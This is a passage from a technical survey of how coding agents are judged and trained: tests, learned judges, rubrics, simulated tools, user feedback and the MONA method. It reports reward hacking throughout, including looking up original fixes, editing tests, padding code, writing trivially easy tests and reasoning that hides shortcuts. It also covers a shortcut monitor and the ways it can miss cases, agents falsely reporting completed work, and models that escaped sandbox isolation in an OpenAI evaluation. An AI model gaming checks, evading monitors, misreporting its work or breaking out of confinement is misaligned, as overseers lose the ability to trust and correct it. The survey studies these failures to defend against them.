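| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated judge alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Training on both signals gave the best result on all four benchmarks, which supports the result on SWE-bench Verified. The 3.0-point lead there amounts to 15 tasks, each attempted once, and each percentage has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Training on SWE-RM scores alone worked about as well as training on tests alone, but SWE-RM had itself been trained on test results. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained on SWE-RM alone improved faster at first but levelled off at a weaker result than the agent trained on both signals.

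It is less clear that poor calibration caused the failures. A perfectly calibrated judge doesn't always give the same update, on average, as the true outcomes, though Shum and colleagues argue that it does. A judge that gives every attempt the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but all the advantages are 0 and the agent learns nothing. Scoring every attempt too high by the same amount spoils the calibration, but the error cancels out within a group, as it does in CER. This kind of training depends mostly on whether the judge gets the order and spacing of the scores right within a group. The judges that failed were probably worse at that too.

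An engineer can check this before training by having the agent attempt each of a few dozen tasks eight times, then comparing the advantages computed from the judge's scores with those computed from the tests. The comparison has to include failures of every kind, because a judge that can identify only the best attempt will still pass a selection test.

### How agents exploit tests and judges

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *The Verification Horizon* proposes three criteria for a verifier that help explain when it happens. A verifier is *scalable* if it can score enough attempts at a reasonable cost, *faithful* if its scores reflect what the user wanted, and *robust* if they still do so when an agent is trying to raise them. The Qwen Team rates tests as scalable and fairly robust but narrow, because they check only a small part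 of what a user wants. It rates model judges as scalable and faithful but easy to exploit, and expert human review as faithful and robust but too expensive to use at scale.

Training can make a rare exploit common. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a hard task work honestly and fail, while the eighth passes by looking up the original fix. The eighth attempt has an advantage of +0.875, and each honest attempt has an advantage of −0.125. On harder tasks, the only passing attempt is more likely to have taken a shortcut.

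Other shortcuts include changing the tests, interfering with the program that runs them and writing code that fits only the visible tests. The Qwen Team removed the leaks it knew about, for example by deleting later commits from the project's history and disabling network access where the task didn't need it. After that, most types of shortcut had a below-average pass rate, but attempts that retrieved an existing solution still passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Although these retrievals made up only 4.3% of attempts, training on test results would tend to increase that share.

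An agent trained on a judge's scores can earn reward by changing how its work looks. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, every extra line with a positive score raised the model's total, so it learned to write longer programs. They then divided the total by the number of lines, but the model could still raise its average by adding comments, which are easier to write than correct code, so they trained the judge to score comments 0. The Qwen Team saw similar padding when judges scored web pages from code and screenshots. Potential-based shaping would have prevented the padding Dai and colleagues first saw, because an extra line that leaves the judge's score unchanged earns nothing.

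How much an agent can gain from a judge's mistakes depends on how the engineer combines the signals.

| Combination | Can whole attempts differ in reward if all fail? | What a failed attempt can gain from an undeserved judge score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM | Yes | Up to 1 point |
| Dai and colleagues | Yes | Up to 0.5 points |
| ReCode | No | Nothing |
| ExecuCritic | No | Something, if the judge agrees with the tests on the rest of the group |
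| Potential-based shaping | No | Nothing in total |

The combinations that let an agent learn from groups in which every attempt fails are also the ones it can exploit. On a task the agent can't solve, only SWE-RM's score distinguishes its attempts, so training rewards whatever raises that score. An engineer who wants the agent to learn from such groups could give the judge a small weight, as Dai and colleagues did, and have people regularly review the failed attempts that it scores highest.

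Rewarding an agent for its visible reasoning, as ReCode does, also risks teaching it to write reasoning that scores well but hides what it is doing.

A judge can also detect shortcuts instead of rating quality. The Qwen Team built a monitor that examines the commands, network accesses, version-control operations and file edits in each training attempt. When these match a known shortcut, such as searching for the original fix, the monitor reduces the reward. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of new attempts, mainly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the team adds any recurring shortcut to the patterns the monitor checks for.

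The team compared training with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. The table gives the average percentage of attempts in each category.

| Result of the attempt | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with a shortcut | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| Passed, with no shortcut detected | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passed in total | 68.79 | 61.09 |

The total pass rate, the sum of the other two rows, fell by 7.7 points. Someone who looked only at test results would therefore have chosen the agent that took shortcuts in over 40% of its successes. Without the monitor, the rate of clean successes also fell sharply late in training, while the total pass rate could remain high.

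However, the training and the measurement both rely on the same monitor. An attempt counts as clean if it passes without triggering the monitor, so an agent that had learned a shortcut not on the monitor's list would appear to have improved. Some of the fall from 28.57% to 0.56% could reflect shortcuts that the monitor missed. The reviewing agent reduces this risk, but it may miss the same shortcuts.

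One could check this independently by running both agents without access to the network or later repository history, so that the known shortcuts are impossible, and having people read a sample of the successes. If the monitored agent still solved about 60% of the tasks, the improvement would be real.

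## Judging code that cannot or should not be run

Training on test results requires running the code from thousands of attempts. In many projects that is impossible or too expensive, and some actions do lasting damage if they go wrong even once. How much an engineer can still check by running something else depends on why the code isn't run.

| Reason | Example | What can still run |
|---|---|---|
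| No working build or test environment | An old project whose dependencies no longer install | The parser, and functions that work by themselves |
| Missing hardware or outside service | Code for a medical scanner or a payment company | Everything up to the call to the device or service |
| Running costs too much | A simulation that takes two days | The same code on a small input |
| The effects cannot be undone | A data migration, a deployment, a message to customers | A dry run, or a run on a copy |

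All four are common. *Dockerless* (2026) describes setting up an environment for every project as a substantial engineering burden, and *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) notes that outside services are usually expensive and unstable. Even when everything works, running the code can take too long. Bruches and colleagues needed several days to build projects and run new unit tests on them, while a model predicted the results in under three hours.

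When code can't be run because the environment or hardware is missing or because running it costs too much, a judge can score the patch after the agent has written it, and a later check may still catch a mistake. An action with permanent effects, such as sending a message to customers, needs to be judged before the agent takes it, because discovering afterward that the message went to the wrong people doesn't undo it.

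Engineers usually run an agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment intended to keep mistakes from affecting other systems, but sandboxes can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were being tested for hacking skill with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about how often an ordinary test run would go wrong. Still, an engineer shouldn't assume that a sandbox makes all code safe to run. OpenAI's technical report lists tighter network access, stricter confinement and regular security testing among the company's responses. For a coding agent, a sensible minimum is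 a sandbox with no production passwords and only the network access the task needs.

### Run whatever part is safe

Before relying on a judge, an engineer should look for a part of the work that can run safely. Many tools offer a *dry run*, which prints the planned changes without making them. Code can also run against recorded responses instead of an outside service, and on a copy of the data instead of the original. Some databases can make a change and then roll it back, but others make changes to a table's structure permanent immediately.

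Each of these can miss some failures. A dry run of a clean-up script may print the right list of files, while the real run stops halfway because it lacks permission to delete one of them. Recorded responses cover only requests already made, and a test on a small input won't run out of memory even if the full input would.

The judge then only has to decide whether the real run could differ from the dry run in a way that matters, rather than whether the whole script is correct. The output of the partial run also gives the judge evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own account of its work.

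### Rubrics written after reading the project

Where nothing useful will run, a judge can at least read the project. Raghavendra and colleagues showed that rubrics could select patches better than generated tests, at least in their own comparison. Their method starts with an agent that explores the project and writes 13 to 26 criteria under four headings:

- *File change*: the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient.
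- *Spec alignment*: the patch does what the issue asks for.
- *Integrity*: the patch does not weaken tests or make broad, unnecessary changes.
- *Runtime*: the code should behave as intended when it runs.

Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and a second model marks it as met or not met.

Criteria are easier to check when the model that writes them has read the project. For one task, a model that had seen only the issue wrote a criterion requiring a change to the code that handles relational operators. After exploring the project, it wrote one requiring a `visit_Compare` method in a class called `EvaluateFalseTransformer`. Writing the rubrics without access to the project lowered the success rate by 4.0 percentage points with one agent and 1.4 with another.

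Criteria can also be too specific, like the over-strict tests that OpenAI found in its audits. When Raghavendra and colleagues used Claude's rubrics to score the developers' own fixes, the average was 0.82, and the recurring problem was criteria that prescribed where to make the edit. A patch that correctly fixes the bug in another file may therefore lose points.

Some patches passed the reference tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubrics. GPT-5 reviewed the criteria these patches had failed and classed 54% as useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual input. It classed the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or mistaken. One of the patches was for Matplotlib, a plotting library that crashed because it passed an empty value to code that expected a renderer. The patch returned a box of zero size, which stopped the crash without supplying the renderer. GPT-5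 had also graded the patches against the rubrics, so a human review would be a better check on the 54% figure.

Rubric scores predicted test results with an AUC of 0.886, though that figure seems to pool patches from different tasks. The selection results are stronger evidence because they required distinguishing between patches for the same bug. With Qwen3-Coder, choosing patches by rubric score closed 56% of the gap between random and perfect selection. Rubrics cost about $0.29 per task for 16 patches, compared with $0.52 for generated tests.

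However, all of these projects could be built, and the agent that wrote the rubrics could run commands in a sandbox. The method may do worse on a project that won't run. Raghavendra and colleagues also haven't used the rubrics as a training reward, and they name reward hacking as one of the problems doing so would raise.

*Dockerless* has been through that harder test. It writes a list of questions about a patch and sends out several agents in parallel to find the answers in the project's files. As a training reward, it gave results 1.4, 2.7 and 1.1 points better than DeepSWE's verifier on three benchmarks. A model still makes the final decision in *Dockerless*, whereas *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) uses fixed rules to decide when the collected evidence supports a verdict. Such rules can stop a model from reaching a verdict without enough evidence, but they can't account for evidence in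 files that were never opened.

### Tracing a patch by reading it

A more direct substitute for running tests is to predict their results by reading the code. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave an agent two patches for the same bug and asked whether they would get the same test results. The agent could read the project and its tests but not run them, though it could run small separate scripts to check how Python itself behaves.

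Researchers compared a plain request with a template that the agent had to fill in. The template required the agent to state what each patch changes, trace every relevant test through the code, and predict whether the test passes before giving a verdict.

For example, the template helped the agent compare two patches meant to print the last two digits of a year in Django, a web framework. One patch called `format()`, which looks like Python's built-in function, and with the plain request the agent concluded that the patches were equivalent. With the template, it looked up the definition and found that Django has its own `format()` in that file, and that this function expects a date and crashes when it gets a number.

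On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% but took almost three times as many steps. The percentages are consistent with 100 pairs that had the same test results and 70 that did not. If that was the split, false alarms fell from 22 to 7, while missed differences fell only from 15 to 12. The gain would then be less impressive than the overall accuracy suggests, because a missed difference lets a wrong patch through.

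Ugare and Chandra also compared 200 patches from another agent with the developers' fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the test results correctly for 93.0% of the patches with the template and 87.0% without it. Half of the patches were correct, a higher share than agents usually reach on hard tasks. If the judge is right 93% of the time on both correct and incorrect patches, 85% of the patches it approves are correct when the agent solves 30% of its tasks, but only 41% are correct when the agent solves 5%.

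The judge was also given the developers' fix and the new tests. This setup suits training on old bugs, where both exist and only an environment to run them in is missing. For a new bug, neither exists, so the 93% figure doesn't apply.

Ugare and Chandra found three main causes of the remaining errors. The agent stopped tracing too early, dismissed a real difference as irrelevant, or guessed what an outside library did from the names of its functions. Such guessing is a serious problem for code that depends on an outside service, because the service's source code is usually unavailable. In such cases, a recorded response from the service helps more than longer reasoning does.

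### Models that predict test results

Tracing takes dozens of steps per patch. A model trained on enough programs with known test results can instead score the code after reading it once.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CODESCALER*, trained such a model on solutions to programming-contest problems. They paired solutions that passed every test with solutions that failed at least one, and trained the model to score the passing solution higher. If r(c) is the score of program c, the model's probability that c⁺ is better than c⁻ is

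P(c⁺ better than c⁻) = σ(r(c⁺) − r(c⁻)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

They then used the scores as a training reward. One danger was that the model might give a high score to a program that looks plausible but isn't even valid code. A parser therefore checks each program first, and the reward is

- ln(1 + e^r) if the program parses, and
- 0 if it does not.

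The logarithm keeps every valid program above zero. Even a program with a score of −3 earns 0.05.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these rewards averaged 38.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 37.0% when trained on the tests themselves. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 43.4% and 39.1%. Two existing reward models did worse than the tests in the same comparison.

Zhu and colleagues also added 20,000 new problems that had no tests, which raised the smaller model's score by about one point, to 39.6%. They present this as a gain of 14.6 points over the untrained model without any test cases, but the model had already made most of that gain with the original 24,000 problems, and the judge had learned from the tests for those problems. One of the existing reward models collapsed in this experiment, as the answers it rewarded kept getting longer.

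Like SWE-RM, CodeScaler removes the need to run tests on each new program but still depends on good tests to train the judge. When Zhu and colleagues instead trained the judge on problems with machine-written tests, the model trained on the judge's scores solved 11.6% of Codeforces problems rather than 16.0%. The judge's AUC of 0.879 was also measured on the same kind of programs it was trained on.

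Speed is a clearer advantage. Choosing among eight programs took 0.31 seconds per problem, compared with 3.20 seconds for a method that writes and runs tests. Writing the tests took about two-thirds of that time, so an engineer who already has tests would save much less. The results also come from contest programs, which are easy to run, so they don't show that the faster method would work on a project that can't be built.

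RM-RF, Bruches and colleagues' model for judging new unit tests, had an average F1 score of 0.69 but did worse on a separate set of projects with tests written by newer models. On that set, its F1 score for predicting whether a test runs at all was between 0.55 and 0.57, depending on the programming language.

Averages can hide errors of this kind. RM-RF estimated that 33% of GPT-5's tests were useful, close to the true figure of 36%. But it estimated 41% for Go, where the true figure was 67%, and 27% for Java, where the true figure was 7%. It also rated 27% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's tests as useful, when only 8% were. Missing dependencies were among the hardest faults for it to detect, although running the test once would reveal them.

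### Invented tool responses

An agent that calls a booking system or a payment service needs a response before it can continue. If the real service is unavailable, a model can write it. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) gave a model the tool descriptions, the history so far and one example of a completed task. When the agent requested a customer's details, the model invented an email address, a date of birth, a credit card and a reservation number that fitted the conversation. At the end, the same model judged whether the agent had succeeded.

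The Simia system worked surprisingly well for training. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 64.7% of office tasks involving two applications after training with simulated responses, compared with 60.8% after training with the real software. On tasks with three applications, it solved 34.5% and 28.6%, respectively. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 50 tasks of each kind, so these leads amount to two or three tasks, but training with the simulation was at least no worse.

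Li and colleagues think the simulation helped because its error messages were more informative. When the agent tried to schedule a meeting, the real software returned a fixed failure message, while the simulator reported that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. Such hints are useful for teaching an agent but would make an assessment misleading, because an agent that needs them won't get them from the real software.

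A simulator also has no access to facts that exist only in the real system. If an agent queries how many customers have no email address, the simulator will produce a plausible number, and an agent that relies on it has not checked the real data. Li and colleagues warn that simulated responses may differ systematically from real ones. Their experiments covered airlines, shops, web browsing, office software and operating-system commands, but not repairs to software projects. *SWE-World* (2026) applies the idea to such projects, using models trained on records of real agent runs to predict the output of each command and the final test result.

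Training a simulator on real responses should make it more faithful. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trained one on requests and responses from more than 7,000 real services, and its responses were closer to the real ones than those of models that were only prompted. It is still safer to use a simulator to look for bad behaviour than to prove good behaviour. *CM2* (2026) cites ToolEmu, a system that uses simulated tools to find risky actions. If an agent deletes a simulated customer database, an engineer learns of the danger without losing real data. But a run without such a failure doesn't prove the agent is safe, because the agent may not have met a situation in which it would delete the database.

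### Web pages that run and still don't work

Running the code is necessary but not enough to judge a user interface. The code often runs without errors, but the menu may cover the text or the "Save" button may do nothing, so a person or a program also has to look at the page and use it.

*The Verification Horizon* first tested judges that read the source code and screenshots, using a rubric of about 26 criteria per page. The judges ranked eight models well by average quality over 671 tasks, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91 against human rankings. But they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of comparisons between two pages. That is poor, even though guessing would score below 50% if ties count as a possible answer. Averaging over hundreds of pages hides errors that matter when a judge has to reward one page over another.

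A screenshot also shows only one state of a page. It can't show whether a form rejects a bad date or what appears after a click. The team therefore built an *interactive judge*, which works in three stages:

1. A model reads the task, the rubric and a description of the page, and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicks, key presses and text to enter.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen, the changes to the page and any error messages.
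3. A judge scores the recording and the source code against the rubric.

The model plans all the actions at once because deciding them one by one would cost more and let early mistakes affect later steps. But the plan can't adapt. If an unexpected pop-up covers the page, the remaining clicks may miss their targets, and a good page could get a bad score.

When the team trained models with judges limited to source code and screenshots, the models learned to write more and more styling and script code, which raised their scores without improving the pages to match. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and scores on test tasks were higher. The team's explanation is that extra code doesn't raise the score unless it changes what happens in the browser. Decorative behaviour could still inflate the score, but it is harder to produce than extra lines of code.

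The team also had a model produce four pages per task and trained it further on pages that the interactive judge had selected. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The comparison is with the model before this training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the judge's selections rather than from the extra training.

### A database migration, step by step

An invented example combines these methods. A booking service uses the scheduling library and stores durations as text, such as "1d 2h", in a table with two million rows. An agent has written a migration that adds a column for minutes, fills it using the repaired helper function and deletes the text column.

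The engineer first runs the migration on a recent copy of the database, in a sandbox that can't reach the real one. The migration takes 40 minutes and leaves 140 rows with no value in the new column because they contain text like "half day". The engineer also stops the migration halfway and restarts it, runs the service's tests against the migrated copy, and measures how long it takes to restore a backup.

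The engineer also converts the minutes back into text and compares the result with the original. All the other rows match, but this check is weaker than it looks because the same rule is used in both directions. The helper counts a day as 24 hours, so "1d" becomes 1,440 minutes and then "1d" again. If some customers book staff by the working day and mean eight hours, the check will pass even though the new values are wrong.

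| Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Does every row convert? | The copy |
| Can the migration restart after an interruption? | The copy |
| Does other code still read the text column? | A judge that searches the source code |
| What happens to bookings made during the 40 minutes? | A judge that reads the migration, then a trial with artificial bookings |
| Does "1d" mean 24 hours or a working day? | A person who knows the customers |
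| May the company delete the original text? | A person with the authority to decide |

The judge should list unanswered questions along with its score. It might find a monthly report that still reads the text column, but it can't rule out that a program in another department, whose code it has never seen, reads it too. It can flag "1d" as ambiguous, but it shouldn't assume the more common meaning.

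Asking a person is clearly right when the answer isn't in the code or the data. For other doubts, the engineer can compare costs. Let e be the chance that a migration approved by the judge is wrong, h the share of such errors that a reviewer would catch, L the loss from an error and C the cost of the review. A review is worthwhile if

e × h × L > C.

If there is a 2% chance of an error that would lose 200 hours of work, and a reviewer catches half of such errors, a review saves two hours of work on average, so a review that takes one hour is worthwhile.

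Few teams run enough migrations to measure the judge's error rate, e, accurately. If the judge has approved 50 migrations and all of them went well, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%, so it is safer to ask by default when a mistake would be permanent.

It is often better to change the plan so that mistakes can be undone. The agent could add and fill the new column but keep the text, with nothing reading the new values yet. If the minutes are wrong, the team can recalculate them from the text. The agent could do this part without further approval after the checks on the copy. The service would switch to the new column once someone has decided what "1d" means, and a person would approve deleting the text a month or two later.

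## Judging long-term value that tests do not show

The checks on the booking migration cover what the code does now. The team will also have to review the code, keep it secure and change it when customers want something new, and tests give little information about any of that. Suppose two repairs of the scheduling library both pass all ten reference tests. One keeps the units of time in a single table, while the other copies the parsing code into every function that needs it. Both get a terminal reward of 1, but a developer who has to add weeks as a unit next year would much rather work from the repair with the table.

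### What reviewers reject after the tests pass

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice measured how far test results and reviewers' judgements differ. METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' hidden tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand and found that none could be merged without changes.

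Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one got the core function wrong. The reviewers estimated that fixing them would take an average of 26 minutes each. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent had done much of the work, but four patches are too few to estimate what percentage. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

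METR (2026) is stronger evidence. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models for SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the 47 original human patches they also reviewed, all of which the projects had merged. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%.

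After that adjustment, acceptance was still 24.2 points below the test pass rate on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that roughly 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and 23% were fit to merge, so about 40% of the passing patches were acceptable, compared with 68% of human patches.

The 2.7 does not include the uncertainty in the 68%, which has a standard error of about 7 points because it comes from 47 patches. The adjusted gap would be about 20 points if the true figure were 61% and about 27 points if it were 75%, so the conclusion would still hold. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the old human patches, which would exaggerate the gap.

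Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Neither study had a separate category for security, so neither measured how often a passing patch leaves a project open to attack.

These results don't show that agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no review comments, whereas human developers usually revise their patches. METR also expects better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different today. But an engineer who selects or trains agents on test results alone ignores something maintainers care about.

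### Making an agent build on its own code

A reviewer who rejects tangled code is predicting that it will cause trouble later. Another way to judge the code is to have an agent build on it and see whether trouble follows. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) built 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase. Every request after the first starts from the code the agent left behind. They call each request a step, but it is far larger than a turn, with a time limit of two to four hours. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language and then upgrades it, one version at a time, to 5.5.

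After each request, hidden tests check the new behaviour, and most also check that earlier features still work. In the 18 tasks about speed, the code must also run faster than a reference solution. An agent solves a task only if it passes every request in the chain. The table shows five of the nine models, each run four times per task.

| Model | Requests passed (%) | Whole tasks solved (%) | Tasks solved at least once in four runs (%) |
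|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8 | 18.5 | 31.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1 | 17.8 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1 | 10.1 | 27.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7 | 6.9 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. Low whole-task scores are expected when each task is a long chain of requests, so this result does not by itself show that agents' code decays as they build on it. If Claude Opus 5.5 passed each of eight requests independently with probability 0.568, it would complete about 1% of the chains. It completed 18.5%, so its successes cluster in particular tasks and runs.

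The agents' own reports were little help in finding the failures. In 52% of failed requests, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Of all requests with such a report, 57% had failed, compared with 65% of requests overall. Zeng and colleagues found that agents often stopped once their own tests passed, and those tests contained the same misreadings of the specification as the code.

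### Can later tests serve as delayed evidence?

More suggestively, agents passed 70.2% of the requests that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Poor early code could explain this gap. But the figures combine all nine models and all the tasks, so the gap could also come from weak models and hard tasks, which produce failures throughout a chain. The code from a failed request may also lack a feature that the next request needs, or contain a bug that the next set of tests checks again. In those cases the later failure adds no new information, because the earlier tests had already found the fault.

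Zeng and colleagues plan a comparison in which each request starts from a reference solution instead of the agent's own code. This would separate the difficulty of a request from problems caused by the agent's earlier work.

To find out about long-term value, an engineer has to compare codebases that pass the same tests today. The value of code c for a future request can be defined much like step value:

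D(c) = Pr(the next request passes | code c, agent).

For the scheduling library, the engineer could have the same agent try eight times to add weeks to each of the two repairs. Suppose it succeeds six times with the table of units and three times with the copied code. Chance could easily explain this difference of 0.375, because the standard error is about 0.23. With 32 runs per repair, the standard error falls to about 0.11. Agents in *Multi-step SWE* spent a median of 45 minutes on each later request, so the 64 runs would take about 48 hours of agent time. That is too long for judging one patch, but reasonable for comparing two ways of training an agent, where the runs can cover many different tasks.

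Later tests can be delayed evidence of code quality if the earlier results were equal, but they only measure how easily this agent can make this change. Code that is easy to extend to handle weeks may be hard to translate into other languages, and an agent may cope with code that people find unreadable. An engineer should use several follow-up requests and keep them secret from the agent during the first task. Otherwise, the agent may prepare for those changes and neglect others.

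### Learning from what users say next

User reactions arrive much sooner than the results of later tests. A user who writes "no, revert it" has rejected the agent's last response, and one who moves on to a new request has probably accepted it. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team collected such reactions from senior engineers at Alibaba, in 125,528 trajectories with 535,737 rounds, each made up of one user message and the agent's complete response.

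A Qwen model labelled the users' verdicts as positive, neutral or negative. It had to quote the words that supported its label and choose neutral when in doubt. It also recorded whether the user was fair, since users sometimes reject work that did exactly what they had asked. Excluding opening messages, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Over half of the negative labels were for errors in carrying out the work, and another 21.1% were for misunderstandings.

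The team trained a model on these labels with a method called Span-KTO. For the agent's response S to one request, it calculates

r(S) = Σ_{t∈S} [log π(y_t) − log π_ref(y_t)],

where y_t is the t-th token of the response, π(y_t) is the probability that the model now gives it in that context, and π_ref(y_t) is the probability before this training. If r(S) is positive, the model has become more likely to write that response. Training minimises

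- −λ₊σ(β(r(S) − z)) if the user approved, and
- −λ₋σ(−β(r(S) − z)) if the user objected.

Here z is a running average of r over recent responses; β, λ₊ and λ₋ are positive constants; and σ is the logistic function. Training makes the model relatively more likely to write responses that users approved of and less likely to write those they rejected. It learns from neutral responses by ordinary imitation.

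Compared with imitating every response equally, Span-KTO raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on a private company benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. Leaving out the rejected responses, which can still contain many useful actions, lowered the average over three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%.

Four of the evaluation's five benchmarks measure whether the agent completes coding tasks, and the fifth measures whether it follows instructions, so they don't show whether users were happier. The results are good evidence that users' reactions contain information about correctness, but only indirect evidence about acceptance or maintenance. To measure acceptance directly, a company could randomly assign users to the old or the new model and count how often they reject or rewrite its work. An engineer who copies the method should also have people label a sample of rounds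 to check the model that reads the messages.

The Qwen Team chose not to train a separate judge on the labels because it expected that a judge would capture only part of what users want and that a stronger agent would learn to exploit the difference. The method therefore produces a better agent but no score for a new patch. It also depends on problems that users notice straight away. These may include a misunderstanding, but a bad design can take months to become a nuisance.

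### Learning from what happens to the code

Wang and colleagues did train a judge, the one that fills in a rubric of 24 features, and they used evidence from further on. They recorded whether users merged the pull request (a proposed set of changes) and how much of the agent's code was still in it at that point:

code survival = (agent's lines in the final merged change) / (all lines the agent added or modified).

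If the agent writes 100 lines and 80 remain, survival is 0.8. Survival is more precise than the merge result, which gives the same label to everything that went into the pull request, including work the user replaced before merging.

Only 4% of the 151,837 pieces of work had a survival label, and only 6% had a merge label. The rubric could be filled in for every piece, so the judge learned to predict the rubric features for all of them and the real outcome for those with a label.

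On 1,083 pieces of work held back from training, the best judge predicted survival with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.65 for a judge trained without the rubric. Two other versions that used the rubric reached only 0.51 and 0.54, and the rubric lowered the AUC for predicting merges from 0.64 to 0.58. This is weak evidence that rubrics help predict real outcomes. Training on real outcomes clearly helped, since judges trained only on benchmark results had done no better than guessing.

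The rubric helped more when the judge selected patches on SWE-bench. On 148 tasks where only some of eight attempts had succeeded, the best judge picked a successful one 73.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% without the rubric and 57.9% for random choice. The gain over random choice is about 24 tasks, or 5 percentage points across the whole benchmark.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a coding model on three equal-sized sets of past work. The model solved 46.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on randomly chosen work, 47.8% after training on work the judge had rated highly, and 50.4% after training on work whose code had survived completely. Training on the judge's choices rather than random ones helped the model solve only eight more tasks. Real outcomes, when available, seem more useful than the judge's predictions of them.

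An AUC of 0.69 may be good enough to decide which patches a person should review first, but not to approve them. The term "survival" is also too broad, because the measure stops at the merge and can't show whether the code lasted a year. A team could measure again after six months, but bad code sometimes survives because people are afraid to change it, and companies remove good code when they drop a feature.

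### An agent that inspects the whole codebase

A project that an agent builds entirely from a written specification has no users yet, and covering it may take hundreds of tests. For such tasks, the Qwen Team uses a second agent as an evaluator. It turns the specification into a checklist, examines and tests the project against each item, and gives an overall score. Unlike most of the judges described so far, it can run the code.

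The team compared the scores with the results of the original projects' tests on 104 tasks, with up to four versions of each project by different models. The first evaluators made mistakes that any engineer building one should look out for:

- They read the code without running it.
- They tested single functions but not whether the whole program started.
- They repaired the code before scoring it, or ran the tests that came with the project instead of writing their own.
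- They explained away failing tests.

With instructions against these habits, the evaluator picked the version with the best test score on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%. A longer list of rules lowered the figure to 59.6%. With Claude Opus 4.7 in place of the Qwen model, the figure was 70.4%, but the versions Claude approved averaged a test score of only 0.615 out of 1.

The evaluator was still useful for choosing training data. A model that scored 11.4 before fine-tuning reached 23.5 after training on 9,139 trajectories the evaluator approved, and 21.6 after training on the same number chosen at random. Training on all 19,050 available trajectories gave 24.8, so filtering helped less than having about twice as much data.

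This comparison checks the evaluator against tests alone, so agreement shows only that the evaluator can partly replace tests nobody has written. If it gives a low score to a tangled project that passes every test, the comparison counts that as an error, even though a maintainer might agree with the score. Checking whether such an evaluator recognises maintainable code would require comparing its scores with maintainers' decisions, or with how often later requests succeed on the same code.

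### Rewarding a step before its results are known

Even if an engineer finds a good measure of later success, an agent trained on it can get more reward by influencing how its later work is measured. This can happen with the obvious training method, which credits a later result to the earlier steps that led to it. For example, the agent can write weak tests for itself.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to avoid this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action at turn t that maximises the expected value of

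r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …,

where r_t is the reward for that turn and γ is the discount factor. MONA instead maximises

r_t + A_t,

where A_t is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must make the estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, because the overseer can approve of preparation. What it learns depends on which preparations the overseer considers worthwhile.

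In their coding experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a short Python exercise and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. The program's reward depended mainly on the share of those tests it passed.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the exercise. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same rewards, but the reward for the program no longer affected training on the tests. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. The pattern held over ten training runs per method.

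Invented numbers show why. The table gives the rewards for two sets of tests and the programs that follow them.

| | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Easy tests | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

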